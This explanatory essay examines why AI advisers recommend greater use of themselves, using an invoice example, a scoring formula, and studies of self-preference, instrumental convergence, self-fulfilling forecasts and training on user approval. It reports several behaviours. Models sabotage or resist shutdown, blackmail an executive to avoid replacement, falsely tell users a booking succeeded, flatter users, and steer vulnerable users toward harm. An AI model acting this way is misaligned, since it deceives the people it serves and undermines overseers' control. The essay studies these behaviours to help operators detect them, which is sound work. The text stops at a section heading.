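# Why AI advisers recommend more use of themselves, and how operators can find the cause

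## Advice that enlarges the adviser's own role

Companies, hospitals and individuals now ask AI systems for advice on decisions they used to make alone or with a human expert. Sometimes the AI system advises them to use it more. For example, a manager whose accounts department keeps paying invoices with wrong amounts might ask the company's AI adviser how to cut the errors. The adviser might recommend that the company send it every invoice, let it approve payments, and triple its computing budget.

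If an AI system advises a manager to have it read every invoice, the advice might be excellent, because the system may well catch mistakes that tired clerks miss. The advice might also be poor, if most of the errors come from a supplier form with no box for the order number, which somebody could fix in an afternoon. The manager has reason to wonder which it is, because the adviser would get a bigger job. Surgeons who recommend surgery and consultants who recommend a second phase of consulting raise the same problem. But a client knows that a consultant gains roughly a fee, while it is much less clear what an AI system gains, or whether "gain" is even the right word.

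Here, an adviser is an AI system that makes recommendations people may carry out. The operator is the person or organisation that asks for the advice and decides whether to follow it. Advice is self-expanding if following it would give the adviser more data, computing power, deployment or decisions to make, whether or not the advice is good.

The invoice recommendation covers most of that list. Sending every invoice gives the adviser more data, approval rights give it more decisions, and the tripled budget gives it more computing power. The recommendation would also cover deployment if the adviser proposed that purchasing and payroll install it. Some of these changes are harder to reverse than others. A company can cut a computing budget next quarter, but it will struggle to withdraw approval rights once the clerks who used to approve payments have left or lost the skill. The *International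 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after some months of working with AI support.

### How far people follow AI advice

The adviser in the example cannot move any money. It only writes text, which changes nothing until the manager acts on it. The strength of this safeguard depends on what people do with AI advice.

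The best evidence that advice alone can change what people do comes from a Chinese hospital. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits. Half of the participating doctors' patients, chosen at random, could consult a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot could not prescribe medicines or order tests, but its advice favored tests over medicines. It attached warnings to most mentions of medicines and recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23%, although only 17% of the patients with access used it. Chen and colleagues attribute the slant to developers' worries about legal liability, which are unrelated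 to enlarging the chatbot's role. Still, care shifted in the direction of the advice, even though patients and doctors were free to ignore it.

Most people move part of the way towards AI advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed each of them one of two AI-generated portfolios, an aggressive one or a cautious one. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. Most participants (81%) revised their choice, and 95% of those moved towards the advice, on average about halfway. Adding a short rationale to the numbers made no detectable difference.

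Other settings give quite different figures. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), customer-service workers at Alibaba followed an AI suggestion in 22.8% of chats when it fitted the issue they were dealing with and in 19.1% when it did not, a surprisingly small gap. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), about 75% of British participants who had discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o reported two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. The share was still above 60% for high-stakes advice. These are self-reports, and 59.5% of a control group that had only chatted about hobbies also reported following advice, so the question probably measures much besides whether people did what the AI advised.

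Trusting an adviser is different from following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after chatting with ChatGPT-5.5, chatting with another participant, or receiving no advice. Participants rated the AI adviser as more convincing than the human one and far more trustworthy (a standardised difference of 0.92 in trustworthiness, where researchers usually call 0.8 large). Yet they gave £25.8 on average after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 after none, and these amounts do not differ significantly. When advisers named a sum, the AI and the humans named nearly the same one, about £36, and 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person already had in mind. The study is therefore a poor test of how far people will follow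 an AI adviser that disagrees with them, and it does not show that AI advice is harmless.

The opposite failure, which psychologists call automation bias, is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Both conditions may well apply to the manager in the invoice case, since comparing the recommended plan with a redesigned form takes effort, and a company that has bought an AI adviser presumably has a favourable view of AI.

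Finding out afterwards whether the advice was right seems to protect people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) let participants discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that always argued for the correct answer or one that always argued for the wrong answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the chatbot that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. The manager will usually lack this feedback. If the company adopts the adviser's plan, the manager can see whether errors fall, but not how the new form would have affected them.

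Partial following also protects less than one might hope, because an adviser can allow for it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser that steers a client's decision towards a target, which may be the truth or may be some institution's objective. In the simplest case the client takes a weighted average of a first guess g and the advice a:

decision = (g + w·a) / (1 + w)

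where w is the client's trust in the advice relative to the guess. An adviser with target t hits it exactly by recommending a = t + (t − g)/w. Suppose the manager thinks the present computing budget is right (g = 1), gives the advice as much weight as the guess (w = 1), and the adviser's target is double the budget (t = 2). Then the adviser should ask for three times the budget, and the manager, splitting the difference, will settle on two. This assumes a client who takes the recommendation as an honest if imprecise estimate; a suspicious client would discount it further. In a forecasting experiment with 69 people, Liu and Sinchaisri found that participants who saw recommendations from two AI sources kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first judgement.

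None of these experiments asked people to give the adviser itself a larger role, so it remains unknown how often operators follow such advice. The figures above measure different things and cannot be averaged, but they make it hard to believe that operators filter out whatever bias the advice contains.

### Four meanings of "itself"

When an adviser recommends more use of itself, "itself" can mean several things, and experimenters have tested different ones.

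The narrowest meaning of "self" is the particular installation running in the accounts department. This self is gone if the company replaces it with a newer version from the same maker. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) uses this meaning in a test where a model judges the same upgrade once as the installed system and once as the proposed replacement.

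More broadly, "the adviser" can mean the model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, wherever it runs. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) told models which model they were, sometimes falsely, and had them advise executives on products that ran on different models. Their ratings tended to shift in favour of products that ran on the model they had been told they were. So "this model" may mean only the name in the instructions, regardless of which network produces the answer.

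An AI adviser may also favour its maker's products and fortunes. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned a possible investment in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its maker, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) uses news stories about AI companies to score each company's models from −1 (entirely favourable to the other companies and unfavourable to their own maker) to 1 (the reverse). xAI's models scored 0.15.

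In the widest sense, an AI adviser's "own role" means the role of AI in general. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models for open-ended advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups. About 75% of the five-item lists included an AI-related option, usually in first place. They call this "prominence" and use "bias" only for separate tests against official records, since nobody knows how often AI should appear on such a list.

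Evidence that models favour AI-written text in general can be misread as evidence that each model favours its own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The same five models had written the machine descriptions, so Żatuchin could separate a model's preference for its own text from a preference for model-written text in general. The general preference was large. For products, the models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may be zero, though the test could easily have missed an effect below about three points.

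In the invoice case, the meanings can conflict. An adviser that favours its maker might recommend the maker's newest model, which would replace the installation that gave the advice. The adviser would look selfless if tested for favouring this deployment, but biased if tested for favouring its maker.

### Three explanations and one formula

An adviser's stake is whatever the adviser, its model line or its maker would gain or lose if the operator followed the advice. An adviser that recommends more use of itself may be serving itself, perhaps because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to keep running and gain resources. Its training or instructions may instead reward advice that increases use, for instance through an engagement reward, a training signal that scores answers by whether users approve, stay or return. The advice may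 also be right, or it may be an honest error, meaning a mistaken estimate of how useful AI is that does not depend on the adviser's stake.

One can put all of this into a single sum. Suppose the adviser ranks plans by

score = V + e + b·S

where V is the plan's true value to the operator, e is the adviser's error about that value, S is how far the plan enlarges the adviser's role, and b is the bonus, the extra weight the adviser gives a plan for each unit of enlargement. Nobody need suppose that a model computes this sum internally. It is a way of keeping the explanations apart.

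Plan A is the redesigned supplier form, and plan B is the proposal to route all invoices through the adviser. Each plan's value is the amount it saves a month, in thousands of pounds.

| Plan | V | e | b·S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: redesign the form | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B: the adviser takes over invoices | 9 | 0.4 | 0.8 × 1 | 10.2 |
| B, but a rival system takes over | 9 | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0 | 9.4 |

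The adviser recommends B by 10.2 to 10, and the company loses £1,000 a month by agreeing. If the same job goes to a rival system, S falls to zero, B scores 9.4, and the adviser recommends the form. This test, called a beneficiary swap, repeats a decision with the gain going to a different system. It removes the bonus without changing the error, but only if the rival would do the job equally well and the adviser misjudges both systems equally. If the rival is worse at reading invoices, V also falls, so a change in the advice doesn't show that the bonus was responsible.

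If the advice is right, V alone explains it, and B would have to be worth more than 10. An honest error is part of e. A self-serving adviser has a positive b, but so does an adviser whose training or instructions reward advice that increases use, so finding a bonus is not enough to identify its cause. Training can also affect e. A model trained on too much enthusiastic writing about AI may overrate every AI plan, including a rival's, and that counts as an honest error here even though training caused it.

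More than one explanation can be true at once, as in the example. B would score 9.4 with the error alone and 9.8 with the bonus alone, and in either case the adviser would have recommended the form. It takes both the error and the bonus to change the recommendation, so an investigator looking for a single cause would not find one.

A biased adviser can still be right. Had plan B been worth 11, it would have scored 12.2 with the error and the bonus, and the operator should still have taken the advice. In general, this adviser recommends B whenever A's true lead over B is smaller than e + b·S, which is 1.2 here, so the recommendation is wrong only when A's lead is between zero and 1.2. That range widens the more a plan would enlarge the adviser's role. A plan that enlarged it three times as much, with the same error, would get a bonus of 2.4 and could win while being worth almost £2,800 a month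 less to the company than the form.

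## The case that the adviser is serving itself

An adviser might favour plans that enlarge its role because a larger role helps it reach some goal of its own. People who take this possibility seriously mostly argue that almost any goal would be enough, and that the adviser need not be greedy or afraid of being switched off.

### Why almost any goal favours survival and resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot will try to stop anyone from turning it off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't play chess once it is off. It will also try to get more energy, time and matter, whoever gets hurt, because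 these would let it play more chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* discusses the 2014 version, in which survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources help with a wide range of goals. For an AI system in an accounts department, better thinking and more resources would largely mean more data and computing power.

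Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modeled agents using a Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states. The agent's actions determine which state comes next, possibly with some chance involved. Each state carries a reward, and an optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible.

A toy case shows how the proof works. An agent can accept shutdown, or stay on and later settle permanently in state A or state B. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 can be assigned to these three end states in six orders, and shutdown gets the top reward in two of them. In the other four, an agent that maximises long-run reward does best by staying on. With 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of two, shutdown would get the top reward in only one order out of a hundred. The general proof works by swapping rewards.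 For every reward function that favours shutdown, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and A produces one that favours staying on, and B adds more cases in which staying on is better.

These results depend heavily on their assumptions. "Most" reward functions means most rearrangements of the rewards, all counted equally, whereas developers try to choose good reward functions, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. The results also assume that the agent sees the full state of its world and acts optimally, which trained systems rarely do. The result about avoiding shutdown further assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time. If only the next reward counts, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, the tendency to keep options open disappears in their main example.

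*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that similar tendencies appear without optimality in a wide range of decision procedures, including any whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. This result still requires choices to depend on outcomes, and an adviser's choices may not.

Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their aims, yet few people try to become one, because trying demands a lot and usually fails. Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random and asks which choices those desires would tend to make rational. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keep the agent's desires as they are, and allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or resources. An agent that wants only to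 deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to acquire advanced technology, because doing so would delay the delivery.

Many requests for advice are closer to the milk example than to endless chess. The manager wants a plan for the invoices by Friday, and an adviser whose goal ends on Friday gains nothing from next year's computing budget. Gallow's and Turner's calculations don't give the odds for a real adviser, though, because both count over arbitrary goals and training does not pick goals arbitrarily.

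### From acting to advising

Unlike the chess robot, which can physically block people from unplugging it, an adviser can act only through what it writes. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an AI system restricted to answering questions, which they call an oracle, and point out that its answers still affect the world. In their model, the oracle chooses from many possible answers. At least one would lead people to release it, and release earns the highest reward, so the oracle chooses that answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately gave the oracle the goal of escaping, so that a design that copes with this case should also cope with milder ones. The model is therefore not evidence that real advisers have any such goal.

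For an adviser to recommend itself out of self-interest, four things have to be true:

1. Its choice of answer depends on what happens after the answer.
2. It represents itself, or a successor with the same goal, as a means to what it is after.
3. It expects people to follow its advice often enough to make the advice worth giving.
4. It can find a plan that enlarges its role and still passes the operator's inspection.

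Suppose training has left the accounts adviser with the goal of getting as many invoices as possible marked "resolved". Even this petty goal is enough to make it recommend plan B, in which it takes over the invoices, because approval rights would let it mark them itself. It presents the plan as a way to cut wrong payments.

Now suppose the adviser's goal is exactly the company's, to make as few wrong payments as possible. It would still want approval rights if it expected to use them well. But the plan's value to the company already includes that benefit, and if the adviser overrates its own skill, that is an honest error. Neither is a bonus in the scoring formula's sense. Instrumental convergence produces a bonus only where the adviser's goal differs from the operator's. Discussions of chess robots don't need to establish that difference, because nobody shares the robot's goal.

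The adviser must also see itself, specifically, as the means to its goal. If a rival system would mark invoices "resolved" just as freely, an adviser with that goal has no reason to prefer itself to the rival. It should favour whatever will carry on the goal, which could be the maker's next model rather than the installation that gave the advice.

Whether slanted advice serves the adviser depends on both the chance that the manager follows it and the chance that the manager notices the slant. Suppose a bigger role is worth 10 units to the adviser's goal, and the manager will follow the advice with probability 0.4. With probability 0.2, the manager will notice the slant and replace the adviser, which would then lose 15 units. The advice has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 1, so the adviser gives it. If closer checking doubles the chance of discovery, the expected value falls to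 −2.

An adviser needs much more skill to disguise a plan that would cost the company a lot of money than one that is only slightly worse than the alternative. Plan B was worth only £1,000 a month less than the new form, a difference easily lost among ordinary estimating errors, so recommending it takes hardly any skill.

### Predictors and self-fulfilling predictions

A system that only predicts may not meet the condition about later events at all. Suppose a developer trains a model on old invoices and scores each prediction against the recorded outcome. The outcome existed before the model answered, so no answer can change it, and training does not reward an answer for its effects.

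*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety proposal on this idea. A predictor is "disinterested" if its training does not favour predictions for the outcomes they bring about. Training has to use a fixed dataset, and the results of the model's answers in real use must not influence training or the choice of the next model. Most of the text in the dataset is labelled as a particular person's claim, so that the model learns to explain a writer's fear of death, for example, rather than copy it. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare, on the grounds that such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions.

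The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that someone builds around the predictor. It also doesn't cover chatbots trained on human approval, because that training rewards answers for their effect on the people judging them.

A commenter on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* thinks a predictor would not learn to give a slightly worse answer now to make the world easier to predict later. They argue that training that scores only the present answer would count this as an error and weaken whichever part of the model produced it. The reply was that this objection missed the original argument and in any case does not rule out self-fulfilling predictions, because a predictor can use those to steer the world without losing accuracy.

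*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to help decide whether to withdraw their money. In the example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each exactly match the probability of a run after readers reacted to them.

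Suppose the newspaper scores the system with the quadratic rule, under which the score is twice the probability given to what actually happened, minus the sum of the squared probabilities. When forecasts don't influence the outcome, honest forecasts earn the best average score under this rule. Here the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each earn 0.82 on average, and the honest forecast of 60% earns 0.52, so the system has no reason to prefer the 10% forecast to the 90% forecast, which sets off a panic. It scores even better if it forecasts a run with certainty. A run then follows 94.6% of the time, and the average score is 0.892, the highest available. The best-scoring forecast is therefore dishonest, and it usually ruins the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches what the forecaster believes,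 unless that forecast is extreme.

The same mechanism could favour an adviser's own use. Suppose the company scores the accounts adviser on how well it forecasts next year's invoice errors, and the adviser can predict its own mistakes more precisely than the clerks' mistakes. It will then score better if the company hands it the invoices, so a forecast that makes the handover look inevitable can raise its score. This requires only that the adviser is scored after people have reacted to the forecast, and it does not need to want to survive. This is an extrapolation from the bank run, not an experimental result.

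*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a system can more easily make its own prediction come true if it is free to choose the wording, because it can pick the phrasing most likely to have that effect. But someone who asks what could go wrong wants a prediction that leads people to prevent the problem.

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a remedy they call a counterfactual oracle. On rare, random occasions, nobody sees the oracle's answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. On all other occasions, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle is scored only on answers that could not have influenced anyone, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

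In one experiment, a small neural network learned to forecast what 26 fictional companies would earn if its forecasts were not published. If a forecast was published, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, this counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, and the company earns 7.8. A system scored on its published forecasts could learn to forecast 10.5 instead, which would come exactly true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle inflates the profit less, but its forecasts are wrong when they are published.

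The remedy is awkward to apply to advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle can predict whether a medical treatment works only if someone tests the treatment when the oracle's answer stays hidden. Likewise, the company would sometimes have to hand over its invoices without reading the adviser's opinion of the idea.

### Favouring itself without a plan

A model could also favour itself without having any goal. Bengio and colleagues suggest that models trained to continue human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation by imitation. A model might simply have learned to associate "me" with "good". It would then give its own role extra weight, whether or not doing so achieved anything.

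*Alignment Tampering* (2026) defines self-preservation and resource acquisition in terms a reader can apply to an answer alone. In a self-preserving answer, the AI stresses how useful and reliable it is and what people would lose by replacing it. In an answer biased towards resource acquisition, the AI asks the user for more information, data or resources to improve their work together. Both kinds of answer sound like an ordinary sales pitch, and a reader can't tell from either whether there is a plan behind it.

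An adviser that recommends itself as part of a plan should lose interest in a larger role if it learns that nobody will act on the advice, or that the company will retire it next week. If it merely has a favourable association with its own name, it should keep recommending itself in both cases, because the association doesn't depend on the consequences. Lehr and colleagues found that models favoured whichever name they had been given. This looks more like an association, although a planning model that believed a false name was its own might do the same.

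The company may lose the same amount in a single decision whether or not the adviser is planning to serve itself. The two cases should differ when somebody tries to correct the slant, because only an adviser that plans has a reason to look for a version of the slant that the next inspection will miss.

### What current models do

Experiments on whether models act to keep running usually give the model some way to interfere with a shutdown. In one, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

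Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, ran a similar experiment at Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem or, when the shutdown came after the task, immediately accepted the shutdown.

| Situation | Share of runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
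|---|---|
| Shutdown notice comes without warning | 7% |
| Instructions mention a possible shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions add that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown also means deletion and replacement by a newer model | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has finished the task | 100% |

A survival drive should have been strongest when shutdown meant deletion, but there were no failures to comply in 1,000 runs, although the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The clarified instructions also ended the resistance in o3 and o4-mini. In the runs where Gemini had been warned and still failed to comply, its written reasoning was about finishing the maths or saving its progress, and in 89% of them the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan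 and Nanda conclude that it was unclear to the models which of two instructions mattered more.

They don't rule out a mild preference for survival, and some resistance remained when Palisade tried clearer instructions. But Palisade's researchers also attribute the behaviour largely to a drive to finish the task, so the two groups disagree less than it may seem. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

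In the discussion beneath the post, one commenter argues that a drive to finish the task is what instrumental convergence predicts. Like the chess robot, the model works out that it can't finish if it is off, and it can work this out again in every new conversation without having a lasting self to protect. The reply is that a user who sets a goal in the prompt can also limit it there, while a lasting goal of the model's own would be far harder to control.

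For advice, the reply seems to me the wrong place to look for reassurance or alarm.

 

An adviser told to cut invoice errors may reason that it could cut more of them if it had approval rights. The chess robot reasons the same way, and so would a competent consultant. This reasoning becomes self-serving only if the adviser's understanding of the task differs from what the manager wants.

Another commenter raises a case that is harder to explain by task completion. In experiments by Anthropic, most models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement, even when they had no explicit goal and the company's documents said that the new system would have the same priorities. A model in that position has little reason to preserve itself as a means to another goal. Some models distrusted the documents, while others simply asserted that self-preservation is critical. Anthropic's researchers suspected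 a mixture of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. A learned association explains the bare assertions at least as well as a plan does.

If pursuing goals leads to self-preservation, we might expect reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn rewards, to strengthen it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks on themes such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model judged whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning of this kind.

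The share that did was 25% after training on example answers and 38% after training on preferences between answers. It peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 12% by the end. In a preliminary check on a larger model of the same family, the share fell from 36% before these later stages to 22% after.

The height of the peak is doubtful, because a second judging model agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers there. Alparslan and colleagues also capped the length of the answers, which may have cut off some of the reasoning. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions to problems that a program can check, such as maths and code. Staying switched on doesn't help a model solve a maths problem, but it might help with a job that lasts for weeks, so the decline is weak evidence about training on such jobs.

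None of these experiments involves a recommendation that a manager could accept or refuse. The upgrade test by Migliarini and colleagues comes closer, since the model only gives a judgement, and Lehr and colleagues collected advice to executives. Both can reveal a bias towards the model's own side, but either a plan or an association would produce that bias. To tell which is responsible, an experimenter would have to change what the adviser expects to happen after it answers, for instance by telling it that nobody will act on the advice, and see whether the recommendation changes.

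## The case that training and instructions reward advice to use AI more

An AI adviser can favour plans that enlarge its role even if it has no goal that a larger role would serve. Slightly more reward for recommending such plans during training is enough to cause this, and so is an instruction to promote a product. The bonus in the scoring formula then reflects a habit or an instruction, and the adviser doesn't need to represent its own future.

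Developers can reward answers after which users come back, or answers that users rate highly, and users tend to like being agreed with. A deployer (a company that builds a service on a developer's model) can also instruct the adviser to favour certain products. Any of these could make an accounts adviser ask for more invoices, but each would slant its advice in a different way. The evidence for some is much better than for others.

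### How a small difference in return rates becomes a habit

Suppose the manager asks the adviser about a disputed invoice. The adviser can give either of two answers that explain the problem equally well, but the second also ends with "give me access and I will handle this from now on". Of the users who get the plain answer, 50% come back the following week. Of those who get the offer, 60% come back, perhaps only because the adviser now holds their files. The developer counts each return as a reward of 1.

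Let p be the probability that the adviser makes the offer. A softmax policy gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If the offer has score x and the plain answer has score y, then

p = e^x / (e^x + e^y)

and the average reward is 0.6p + 0.5(1 − p). Training by policy gradient nudges both scores in the direction that raises this average fastest. With a step size of 1 and exact gradients, meaning no noise from sampling, each step adds 0.1·p(1 − p) to x and takes the same amount from y. If the scores start out equal, the first step raises the probability of the offer from 50% to 51.2%. It then goes on rising:

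| Training steps | Probability that the adviser makes the offer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 60% |
| 24 | 75% |
| 66 | 90% |
| 540 | 99% |

The users' preference is slight. An adviser that made the offer in proportion to how often each answer brings people back would make it about 55% of the time. Training goes past that rate because every step makes the offer more likely as long as it earns any extra reward. If the gap were one percentage point instead of ten, training would reach the same result in about ten times as many steps. In practice, the main protection for users is that a rare answer becomes common slowly. If the adviser started out making the offer only 1% of the time, it would need about 600 steps to reach 90%.

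Training can favour the offer even when it makes the answer worse. Suppose the developer adds a quality score between 0 and 1 to the return rate. The plain answer scores 0.80 for quality, and the answer with the offer scores 0.75 because the access isn't needed. The totals are 1.30 and 1.35, so training still favours the offer, though half as fast as it would on return rate alone. The higher return rate acts as a bonus worth 0.1 of quality, which nobody at the developer chose to give.

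Users often return because the advice was good. If the adviser really did save the manager two hours a week, the manager would come back, and rewarding returns would teach the adviser to be useful. Rewarding returns causes trouble only when people come back for reasons unrelated to the value of the advice, such as the effort of moving their files elsewhere. How often that happens with AI advisers would have to be measured, and the 60% in the example is invented.

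An adviser with this habit would make the offer even to a company that was about to retire it, unless its training had included such cases. So would an adviser that merely associates its own name with good things. But a system trained on returns might also learn to plan for them, so knowing that a reward produced the bonus doesn't show whether the adviser now pursues a larger role as a means to some further goal.

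### Training on users' approval

Approval is easier to collect than returns, since an app only needs a thumbs-up button. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a developer trains a model on approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training and almost always behaved well. Other models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, had it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process until the users' satisfaction stopped rising.

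Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give the model lower ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users talked to a chatbot therapist about habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those habits.

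When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to target those users with it and give the other 98% proper advice. The background notes for the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, though the effect persisted when the notes left this out. If the same happened with advice to use AI more, a developer that checked a random sample of conversations might see almost none of it, while the operators most inclined to hand things over to AI would get a great deal.

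Correcting the model proved harder than Williams and colleagues expected. When they mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples, the model did better on public tests for flattery and toxicity, but its harmful therapy advice hardly declined. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. An inspector would find this harder to catch than a false confirmation.

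The model's written reasoning would not have helped much either. When the researchers asked it to think in a private scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. An accounts adviser trained in a similar way might explain plausibly that full access to the ledger is in the company's interest, but its explanation would be poor evidence of why it recommended that access.

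These were small models from 2024, although the same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The experiments involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble. They cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, who found with real people that training on human ratings can teach a model to convince raters that wrong answers are right. I think the mechanism is established, but its frequency in commercial products is unknown.

 

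None of the four settings let the model recommend a larger role for itself. The booking result suggests that approval could sometimes lead a model to recommend less use of itself. The model steered people away from a task because it kept failing at it and got bad marks for failing. An accounts adviser that made visible mistakes with foreign invoices might likewise learn to recommend that the clerks keep handling those invoices themselves.

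### Why agreement brings people back

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is and how people react to it in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Across 11 models, AI answers endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than human answers did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

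Three experiments with 2,405 participants then compared agreeing advice with disagreeing advice. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those whose chatbot agreed with them became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers as better, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions about 13% higher, or 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

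A developer that trained on such ratings would be rewarding its model for agreeing. Raters are unlikely to correct for this, because they don't seem to notice the difference in objectivity. Stanford University's summary of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, reports that participants rated the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots as equally objective.

However, the 13% is based on how likely participants said they were to come back, and nobody observed whether they did. In the live chat, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper). Most people would hesitate to go back to an adviser that had condemned them for eight turns. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot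 because participants often read neutral answers as agreement, so the experiments can't show how much an adviser would gain by flattering people instead of being tactful and fair.

Sycophancy also gives an adviser no consistent reason to recommend itself. Suppose one manager wants automation and another thinks the clerks are doing fine. A sycophantic adviser would tell the first to route every invoice through it and the second to change nothing. An adviser trained on how often users return would ask both for access. So if an adviser recommends a larger role even to managers who have said they don't want one, sycophancy is a poor explanation.

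Sycophancy could still increase the total amount of advice to use AI more, because people who consult an AI adviser are presumably keener on AI than people who don't, and a sycophantic adviser would amplify what they already believe. This may be the more likely problem for a company that has just bought an AI system and wants to hear that it was worth the money.

### Brand bias and feigned friendship in older models

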